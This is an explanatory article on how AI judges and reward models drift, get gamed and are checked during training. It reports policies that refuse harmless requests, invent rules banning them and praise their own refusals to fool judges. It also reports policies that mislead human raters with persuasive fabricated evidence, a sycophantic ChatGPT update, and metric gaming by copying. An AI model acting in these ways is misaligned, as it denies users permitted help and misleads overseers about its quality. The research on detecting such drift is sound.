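| The answers | The policy stops recommending melatonin and prints a table of doses by age. The judge accepts this. | The policy asks for the child's weight and works out a dose. The judge accepts this too. |

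The policy's score rises in all three cases. A record of edits would reveal the first cause. To find the second, someone has to show the new judge the old answer. In the third case, the new judge would still reject the old answer. The rule doesn't specify whether a calculated dose is information or advice, so the judge has settled that question by default, without misreading the rule.

### One rule alone and the same rule among 57

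A judge can read the same rules differently even if its parameters don't change. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, Princeton, 2026) tested six judge models on 500 conversations, using a simplified Model Spec with 57 rules. Each judge checked every rule in a separate request, then checked the whole list in one request. A conversation that violates any rule also violates the list, so the two procedures should agree.

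Verdicts from checking one rule often disagreed with verdicts from checking all of them. On their project page, Liao and colleagues show a case from their study in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 judged an answer about melatonin. When it checked only the rule on regulated advice, it found that the answer "crosses from general information into regulated medical advice". When it checked all 57 rules, it found no major violations. Liao and colleagues call this *multi-rule inconsistency*.

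The judges' verdicts on individual rules had changed. They were not simply losing track of a long list, because when they had to write down a verdict on each of the 57 rules before the overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones. Depending on the judge, 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and nearly all the differences were towards leniency. Many of the largest were on style rules, such as being concise. But all six judges were also less likely to find a violation of the rule against pursuing goals other than those the model was given.

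Inconsistency grew with the number of rules, from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of this growth may come from false alarms adding up. If a judge that checks rules separately raised a false alarm on 2% of them, independently, it would wrongly report at least one violation in 4% of conversations with two rules and in 68% with 57. A whole-list verdict that avoided these false alarms would count as inconsistent with the separate checks. The study has no correct verdicts for comparison, so it can't show which procedure is right more often. Some of the leniency of whole-list verdicts may also be reasonable, since lawyers too read each provision of a statute in light of the rest.

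Liao and colleagues tried three remedies. The first, making the judge go through the rules one by one, reduced inconsistency for three models and increased it for two. The second, training, worked better. They rewarded one judge, Gemma-4-31B, when its verdict on the whole list of rules matched what its original verdicts on single rules implied, and inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The third was to keep the judge unchanged and have a model rewrite the rules to remove ambiguity. The best two of ten rewritten rulesets made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent and 4.0% inconsistent. Both added explicit priorities and exemptions, which may change what the rules require as well as how clearly they express it. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that never finds a violation is perfectly consistent.

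The main result shows that a judge's reading of the principles can change without retraining, but not that retraining on a policy's answers changes it. The training experiment comes a little closer to testing this because it compared the same judge's verdicts before and after an update. 36.4% of whole-list verdicts changed, but only 3.7% of single-rule verdicts did. However, that training was designed to change the whole-list verdicts and used no answers from a policy in training.

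Adding a rule between training rounds risks changing how the judge applies the old ones. Rewording the rules can have a similar effect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that judges respond sensibly when safety rules become more lenient, with almost every changed verdict going from unsafe to safe. But their verdicts also changed when the rules were reworded without changing their meaning. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that after a rubric edit a judge can keep its benchmark accuracy while its preferences shift outside the benchmark, and that a policy trained on its labels picks up the shift.

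### Why developers rewrite criteria during training

Despite these risks, a good reason to change the text is that a criterion every answer meets no longer helps the policy learn which answers are better. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured this in a system where one model writes both the answers and the rubrics, and a smaller frozen model does the scoring. All eight answers to a prompt received the same score in about a quarter of cases. In 95.5% of those ties, every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1, so the rubric had become too easy.

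Their method, RACE, addresses this by training the model to write more discriminating rubrics. One prompt is to find the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. At step 50 of training, the rubric required the answer, 144, a suitable method, and an explanation of why the best rectangle is a square. At step 350, it required the substitution y = 24 − x, so a correct solution by another route could have lost marks. By step 700, the rubric no longer required that substitution.

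RACE uses no outside labels to decide whether such a change is an improvement. It takes the answers that the old rubric scored highest and lowest, and rewards a new rubric for separating them in the same direction. If the old rubric scored the worse answer higher, the new one is rewarded for doing the same. About 5% of the pairs were nearly tied under the old rubric, so the rewarded direction for those pairs is close to arbitrary. On RewardBench 2, a test with labelled preferences, the rubrics scored 49.2%, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary reward model. However, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the policy trained with RACE did 9.5 points better on average than one trained against that reward model.

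*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) explains why it isn't enough for a criterion to separate answers. If a share p of the current answers meets a criterion, the criterion receives a reward of p × (1 − p), which is highest when half of them meet it. Reversing every verdict would leave this reward unchanged, even though the worst answer would come first. A trivial criterion, such as whether the answer contains a bulleted list, can also receive the maximum reward. DynamicRubric therefore applies each new rubric to a second set of answers that already have a ranking, and rewards it for reproducing that order. This ranking anchors the rubrics, but its answers don't come from the current policy and may not cover the policy's newest mistakes. A model trained with this method answers tens of millions of requests a day in WeChat's search service.

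### MetaRubric and the question of approval

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, try to reword criteria without changing what the criteria require. They begin with a failure they call *vacuous credit*, in which a judge marks a criterion as met although the answer lacks the required content. In one example, a rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived. The answer only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit. To test how common this is, Fan and Yoon deleted the required content from 1,000 answers that had been marked correct. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of them, and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%.

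MetaRubric trains the policy in stages and holds the rubric fixed within each stage. Between stages, a model uses the policy's recent answers to find a vague criterion and proposes clearer wording, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". The new wording is accepted only if it brings the judge's verdicts on 20 held-out cases closer to reference verdicts and a reviewer confirms that the original requirement is intact. The method also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, but a "nice-to-have" can never outweigh a comparable "must-have".

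Between 39.4% and 70.2% of criteria stayed unchanged, depending on the dataset. Fan and Yoon then tested whether the final rubric was enough by itself by using it from the start to train a new policy on medical conversations and on questions about dental X-rays. The table compares this run with their other results for 4-billion-parameter models; the scores for the initial rubric are calculated from the drops they report.

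| Training | Medical conversations | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Final rubric from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| MetaRubric with the initial rubric throughout | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Ordinary training with a fixed judge | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| MetaRubric with rewriting | 13.02 | 26.35 |

The final rubric recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the full method's gain, and it did no better than the initial one. Fan and Yoon suggest that a rubric works best when it matches the policy's current errors, so criteria refined for late mistakes may do little for a policy early in training. That is plausible, but each result comes from a single training run. MetaRubric without rewriting also did worse than ordinary training, which suggests that either chance or other parts of the method have a sizeable effect. If the finding holds, outsiders who want to know what standard shaped the policy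 will need every version of the rubric and the dates on which each applied, not just the final one.

GPT-5.4-mini proposed the new wording, supplied the reference verdicts, carried out the final review and served as the judge during training. These were separate requests, and the reference verdicts used the original criteria, which should limit drift in the text. But if GPT-5.4-mini misreads a criterion, it will probably misread it in every role, and the rewriting could make that misreading part of the official text. Physicians wrote the original criteria for the medical conversations. The rewriting changed 4,727 of the 10,448 criteria in that dataset, and Fan and Yoon describe no step in which a physician approved the changes.

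The best evidence that the rewriting did no serious harm comes from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with expert answers. MetaRubric's accuracy there was 6 to 20 points higher than ordinary training's. However, one criterion in each training rubric contained the correct answer, so this test is weak evidence about criteria without an answer key.

### Learning criteria from experts' comments

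Experts can influence a rubric without writing it. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) start from comments that reviewers leave in the margins of a draft. A language model infers a rubric from the comments, uses it to predict what the reviewer wrote about other passages, and revises the criteria behind the wrong predictions. After ten rounds of revision, they keep the version that predicts best on held-out drafts.

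On research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine. One of the new criteria is that literature reviews should compare papers, not just list them. Averaged over nine tasks, the predicted comments scored 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first version and 4.93 with the revised one, so most of the improvement came before any revision. Only two of the nine tasks used comments from real reviewers. A language model wrote the comments for the other seven, and an AI judge did the scoring.

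This method ties a rubric to people more closely than MetaRubric does, because a criterion survives only if it helps predict what the commenters noticed. But people might not approve of every criterion that does. When Yoshida and colleagues compared their rubrics with reference rubrics in six fields, revision improved coverage in five but added more unwanted or inappropriate criteria in four. An expert could probably strike those out quickly, as experts are allowed to do in VeriFine, the driving system described earlier. Yoshida and colleagues did not train a policy with their rubrics, so it is unknown whether the criteria would remain reliable if a policy were trained to satisfy them.

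### Testing the judge on the same cases in every round

No study appears to have kept a set of principles fixed and tracked, case by case, how a separate judge applies them as developers retrain it on a policy's answers. Experiments with self-grading models come closest. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge's average score for the original model's answers rose, although neither the answers nor the rubric changed. Retraining can therefore change how a judge applies a rubric, at least when a model trains on its own gradings. But the average doesn't show which parts of the rubric the judge applied more leniently. *CREAM* (2024) compares a self-rewarding model's rankings with those of the previous round's model to decide which rankings to trust. This comparison could miss slow drift, because the change between rounds may be small.

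Replacing one judge model with its successor is a similar test without the training loop. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of three models the same rubric and the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. That is close to the 70% turnover expected from random selection, so the new judge had mostly stopped distinguishing between proposals. The new versions were developer releases, not rounds of RLHF, but they show that average scores can hide the most important change, in this case the loss of discrimination.

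*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) provides most of the design for a proper test. Humans label a fixed set of cases before monitoring begins, and the current judge repeatedly rescores them. Since the cases never change, any change in the results must come from the judge. The method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product under evaluation. It also raised an alarm when Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, so it can distinguish a changed reading from an edited text only if developers hold the text fixed.

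For a judge in a training loop, the test could work like this:

1. Before training, developers freeze the principles and collect several hundred answers, including clear violations, clear passes and borderline cases. Several people label each one. Neither the judge nor the policy ever trains on them.
2. After every round, the new judge scores all the cases several times with identical settings, checking each principle alone and within the full list. The results from Liao and colleagues show why both are necessary.
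3. Developers compare each judge with the first one and with the human labels, not only with the previous judge. They record which verdicts changed and in which direction.
4. For comparison, they retrain a second judge equally often on new answers from the *original* policy. If its reading moves just as much, the policy's changing answers are not the cause.

Repeated scoring matters because AI judges are noisy. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of outcomes for individual prompts changed when the same comparison was rerun unchanged. If 24% of verdicts differ between two rounds, most of those differences could be noise. Frequent checking also causes false alarms. In Li's experiments, a standard statistical test repeated after every new score flagged a change in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

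Developers who save every text, judge and answer can also estimate how much each change contributed. Suppose the judge found violations in 30% of answers in round one and 10% in round three. They first rescore the round-one answers with the original judge and the new text, and get 26%. With the new judge as well, they get 15%. The edit then accounts for 4 points, the new reading for 11, and the new answers for the remaining 5. (Making the changes in a different order can give a different split, so it is worth trying more than one.)

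The last 5 points are the hardest to interpret. The policy may have stopped giving medical advice, or it may have started calculating doses. Rescoring old answers can't show which happened, so people have to read the new answers and decide how the rule should apply to them.

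## How far human raters and independent AI judges can detect joint drift

Joint drift looks like success when measured by the training judge's scores, so developers need an outside check, usually human raters or an AI judge that had no part in the training. Either can share the training judge's errors.

### Raters who accept more wrong answers after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes mistakes harder for people to spot. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The team hired 35 experienced readers to judge the first task and 10 students who knew Python to judge the second. The readers had three minutes per answer, while the students had ten and could run the program on their own tests. Raters earned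 more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training.

For the questions, the reward came from one of two reward models: a general one trained on public votes on chatbot answers, or a specialised one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. A program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the raters, who had written only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

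| Set-up | Change in raters' approval (points) | Raters' error rate (%) | Wrong answers that raters accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Raters approved more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after. Raters used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the result. After training, the policy's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which the programs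 often passed. In one pair of faulty programs, the later one passed every test that its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one.

The experiment had one round and a fixed reward, so it could not show joint drift. But if these raters had labelled the next batch, with the general reward model they would have accepted about 70% of the wrong answers instead of 47%, and a judge retrained on their labels would have learned to reward persuasive mistakes. They would also have been a poor outside check on the programs, because their verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test reward (0.59) than with correctness (0.49).

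Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, object that the training set-up was broken. The reward model for the question-answering task never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being correct. The policy saw only the opening of each passage, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of these openings didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

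They then gave both models the whole passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% under the original recipe. When they kept the new model but shortened the passages again, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but not all of the difference between the two experiments. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not use human raters.

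Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, appears with a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes.

The critique successfully challenges the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading policies, because a policy that could learn the right answers mostly did. But it does not undermine the finding about the raters. When a policy had trained against a judge that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, people did not notice, and they became worse at telling the difference themselves. The programming result also seems more robust. Shortening affected about a third of the problem descriptions, and the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws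 explained most of the effect in the programming task.

People can still provide a good outside check if they have enough time. The answer key for the reading questions came from three to five people per question, who worked without a time limit.

### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written within a week of the withdrawal, gives the company's own account.

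The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Three checks came before the release:

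| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured approval and use, which flattery can raise |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody named sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the other two |

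The user trial was barely an outside check, because it counted thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, after training had rewarded the model for earning them. The expert testers judged the model against the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy and which the update hadn't changed. They came closest to detecting the problem, but their feeling that something was off was easy to overrule when the metrics looked good.

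OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases based on qualitative evidence, even when user trials look good. It did not say whether it had retrained a reward model on answers from earlier versions of the policy, so the episode is better evidence about outside checks than about the retraining loop.

### When people's preferences change too

ChatGPT's users could be compared with testers whose standards had not changed, but no such comparison is possible if everyone's standards move. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this situation as a loop. In each round, users choose their favourites from the model's outputs, the next model trains on those choices, and the users' preferences then shift towards whatever the new model typically produces.

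Suppose that answers are either candid or flattering, and that users begin by giving equal weight to candour and flattery. The starting model happens to flatter 60% of the time. If users choose from a large number of candidates, each round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by

exp(weight on flattery − weight on candour)

The users then move their weights halfway towards the model's new mix of answers. With these illustrative settings, the model gives:

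| After round | Flattering answers (%) | Users' weight on flattery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 55 |
| 3 | 66 | 63 |
| 5 | 78 | 73 |
| 10 | 99 | 96 |

After ten rounds, the users sincerely prefer flattery and, if surveyed, would endorse nearly everything the model does. But if the starting model had flattered 40% of the time, the same users would have come to prefer candour just as strongly, so their endorsement reflects how often the starting model happened to flatter.

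Wei and colleagues prove that any single kind of output can take over in this way if it starts with a large enough advantage. Mixing enough fixed reference data into every round prevents this, and the system then settles at the same point wherever it began. In the example, drawing half of the training data from a set with equal numbers of candid and flattering answers is enough. But at the same sharpness of choice, the general proof, which relies on a bound on how strongly one round depends on the last, would guarantee this result only with more than 99% reference data.

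Reference data serve as an anchor, but someone has to choose them, and in this model that choice also determines what users will come to like. The model's rule for how preferences shift is also an assumption. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased writing assistants can change people's opinions, but their experiments used small image generators and GPT-2, an early language model.

A claim that humans endorse a system's outputs is incomplete unless it specifies which humans, and when. They could be the current users, the same users before they used the system, or people who have never used it. Using the system doesn't always corrupt people's standards. Someone who used to want reassurance may learn from candid answers to value candour. Asking people who haven't used the system can reveal that users' standards have changed, but not whether the change is for the worse.

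### A refusal that impressed stronger judges

An AI judge with fixed parameters can't change in this way, but it can still be easy to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to label data for training smaller judges. Some judges scored an answer immediately, while others reasoned first. They then froze the judges, trained policies against them, and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers.

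The policies trained against judges that scored immediately overoptimised as usual. When policies were trained against reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose along with the training judge's, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who looked only at these curves would have concluded that reasoning judges prevent overoptimisation.

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 of the answers, all of which followed the same strategy. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused on the ground that platform rules forbade it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request.

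The answers were useless, and most people would have rejected them within seconds, yet the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. A second policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts. Its methods included inventing extra requirements that its own answer met, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as the user's.

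The trick seems to have worked on judges that hadn't supplied the reward because the reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues left out the training on this reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well (85.1 instead of 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but policies trained against such judges fooled only the judges they had trained against. A training judge taught to reason like the outside judge seems to also acquire weaknesses that a policy can exploit in both.

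GPT-4.1 played no part in training the judges, so this doesn't fully explain its mistakes. But it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b and may be too similar to it to serve as an independent check. Meta's two chatbot judges, trained on the same kind of labels, also both favoured the version that failed with users. Even after Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick directly, the model still failed to detect it.

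### How much a stronger judge helps

Developers would like to know which judges are hardest to fool. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics problems against a range of frozen judges, which were given the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the half-billion-parameter policy on new problems, before training and after 150 steps.

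| Judge | Answers the judge accepted (%) | Answers that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 59 → 94 | 33 → 21 |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges accepted fewer of the policy's wrong answers. Across families, size didn't reliably predict a judge's performance, since the three largest judges gave very different results. This policy didn't clearly improve even when Wang used the answer key to reward correct answers, so the best judge's errors don't explain why accuracy stayed flat under it. With the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, rewards from the answer key raised accuracy by about 5 points, but none of the judges produced a gain that Wang could distinguish from noise.

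A judge that is much more capable than the policy can still be fooled. In a comparison that Wang had planned in advance, the policy fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner in the pairing with the larger gap in ability. The judge's initial skill at telling right answers from wrong ones seemed to matter more than the gap, although 12 pairings are too few to settle the question.

Some of the mistakes that got through were simple. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution whose only error was in the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A judge that worked out its own answer before reading the solution would probably have caught this.

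### Judges that check only part of the answer

An outside judge can also detect problems that the training judge misses, if it evaluates a different aspect of the output. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies systems that retrieve passages and answer from them. Developers often reward such a system for faithfulness, the share of its sentences that a checker finds supported by the passages. The easiest way to raise this share is to copy sentences from the passages. Every standard training method in the study raised the reward, but two AI judges that compared whole answers preferred none of the resulting policies to the untrained model.

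The study's own method rewards the model for the sentences it writes itself. It cut the error rate in those sentences by a median of 38%, and human annotators confirmed the drop. But the two judges rated the trained model's answers only about as good as the untrained model's. Without that comparison, the higher reward would have suggested that the answers had improved.

*Automated Call for Action* (2026) points out that faithfulness scores compare an answer with whatever the system retrieved, so a report that relies on the wrong document can still score well. If a student asks about this year's deadline for postponing an exam and the system retrieves last year's rules, an answer that quotes them accurately is fully supported but useless to the student. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a policy assistant for students, an AI judge and human raters gave almost the same average score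 for grounding in the sources (1.67 and 1.63 out of 2), but the judge scored correctness higher than the humans did (1.44 compared with 1.24). Such a judge could miss some of a policy's drift towards well-supported wrong answers.

A judge's score can diverge widely from the truth. In one test in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), optimising a hypothesis-writing system for an AI judge raised the judge's score from 6.63 to 8.75, while the share of the system's claims that were true fell from 40% to 3%, no better than picking claims at random.

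### An agreement rate measured on the wrong cases

Before relying on a judge, developers usually measure how often it agrees with people. The agreement rate can be badly inflated if it comes from the same cases they used to improve the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) tuned a judge's instructions for rating code on a five-point scale. The judge gave exactly the same score as human engineers 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

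The full set includes the tuning cases, so the result on new cases must have been worse. If the judge matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. However, engineers had scored only the original 15. For the rest, Wahi used labels from another model, whose scores had been within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Some of the drop may come from that model's mistakes, and the judge's rate of agreement with people on new code is unknown.

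Only the judge's instructions changed here. Its parameters stayed the same, as did those of the judges used by Wang and by Liu and colleagues during policy training. Wen and colleagues also kept their rewards fixed. These studies show how outside checks can fail, but none tests an outside check over several rounds in which the training judge also learns.

Wahi also saw an optimiser exploit a judge that compared an agent's explanations with human ones, by rewriting the agent's instructions so that every explanation contained terms that the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding faults. As with the fixed audit sets that Lamparth and colleagues studied, an agreement rate measured before this change would not have indicated how reliable the judge was afterwards.

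Small differences between policies are particularly suspect. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared two models on 30 cases and found that one led by 0.10. The lead disappeared when a stronger judge from the same family rescored the same answers.

### Scoring every policy with every judge

*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a study of self-improving robot policies, proposes a *sealed* judge, whose test data, parameters and schedule are hidden from the training process. The same version of the judge scores both the old policy and the new one, so a change in the judge can't be mistaken for a change in the policy. A developer who saves every policy and judge can score all the policies with each judge.

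Judge 1 learns from the starting model's answers, and policy 1 trains against judge 1. Judge 2 then learns from policy 1's answers, and so on. Each judge picks between a policy's answer and the starting model's answer to the same prompt, which avoids comparing scores on different scales. Two groups of people who supplied no training labels do the same. One group has three minutes per pair, and the other has no time limit and can look things up. The numbers in this table are all invented and give the percentage of pairs in which the policy's answer wins.

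| Case | Policy | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Hurried people | People who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1 | 75 | 62 | 60 | 63 | 59 |
| Correction | 2 | 70 | 78 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Correction | 3 | 66 | 74 | 80 | 78 | 76 |
| Joint drift | 1 | 75 | 76 | 77 | 63 | 59 |
| Joint drift | 2 | 70 | 78 | 79 | 69 | 54 |
| Joint drift | 3 | 66 | 77 | 80 | 75 | 47 |

Each policy's win rate with its own judge is the same in both cases (75%, 78% and 80%), and so are judge 1's verdicts on all three policies. Judge 1 rates each policy lower than the one before, but this is not by itself a sign of drift. It also happens under correction, because the later policies make fewer of the mistakes that judge 1 overrated.

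Correction and joint drift first differ in the rows for policy 1, whose answers never change. Under correction, the newer judges lower its win rate from 75% to 62% and then 60%, close to the 59% from people who can check the answers. Under joint drift, the newer judges rate the same answers slightly higher. A falling win rate doesn't by itself prove correction, because judges that cycle between errors also rate old answers lower.

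The last column distinguishes correction from joint drift. Under correction, each judge's overestimate of its own policy shrinks from 16 points to 11 and then 4. Under joint drift, it grows from 16 to 24 and then 33. If judge 3 prefers policy 3 in 80% of pairs and people do so in only 47%, they must disagree on at least 33% of the pairs. Even with equal win rates, they could disagree on individual pairs, so developers should also compare the verdicts pair by pair.

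The hurried raters see steady improvement under both correction and joint drift, so developers who relied only on them would mistake joint drift for correction. An outside AI judge could provide another set of verdicts, but these deserve trust only if the judge has agreed with people who can check the answers, on answers from the newest policy.

With 400 pairs per policy, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the fall from 59% to 54% after round two could be chance. The fall to 47% after round three almost certainly isn't. A developer would need roughly 1,600 pairs per policy to detect a 5-point fall reliably.

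Averages can also hide an error that affects only one kind of question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The policy then refused 98% of new questions of that kind, but neither its overall accuracy nor abstention rate revealed the loss. Developers should therefore tabulate results separately for each kind of question that matters to them.

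The standards of the people in the last column may also change. In every round, developers can ask newly recruited people, some of whom have never used the system, to compare some of the original pairs again. If policy 1's win rate on those pairs rises from 59% to 70%, the answers can't be the reason, because they are the same, and the developers have to decide which group's standard the judge should learn.
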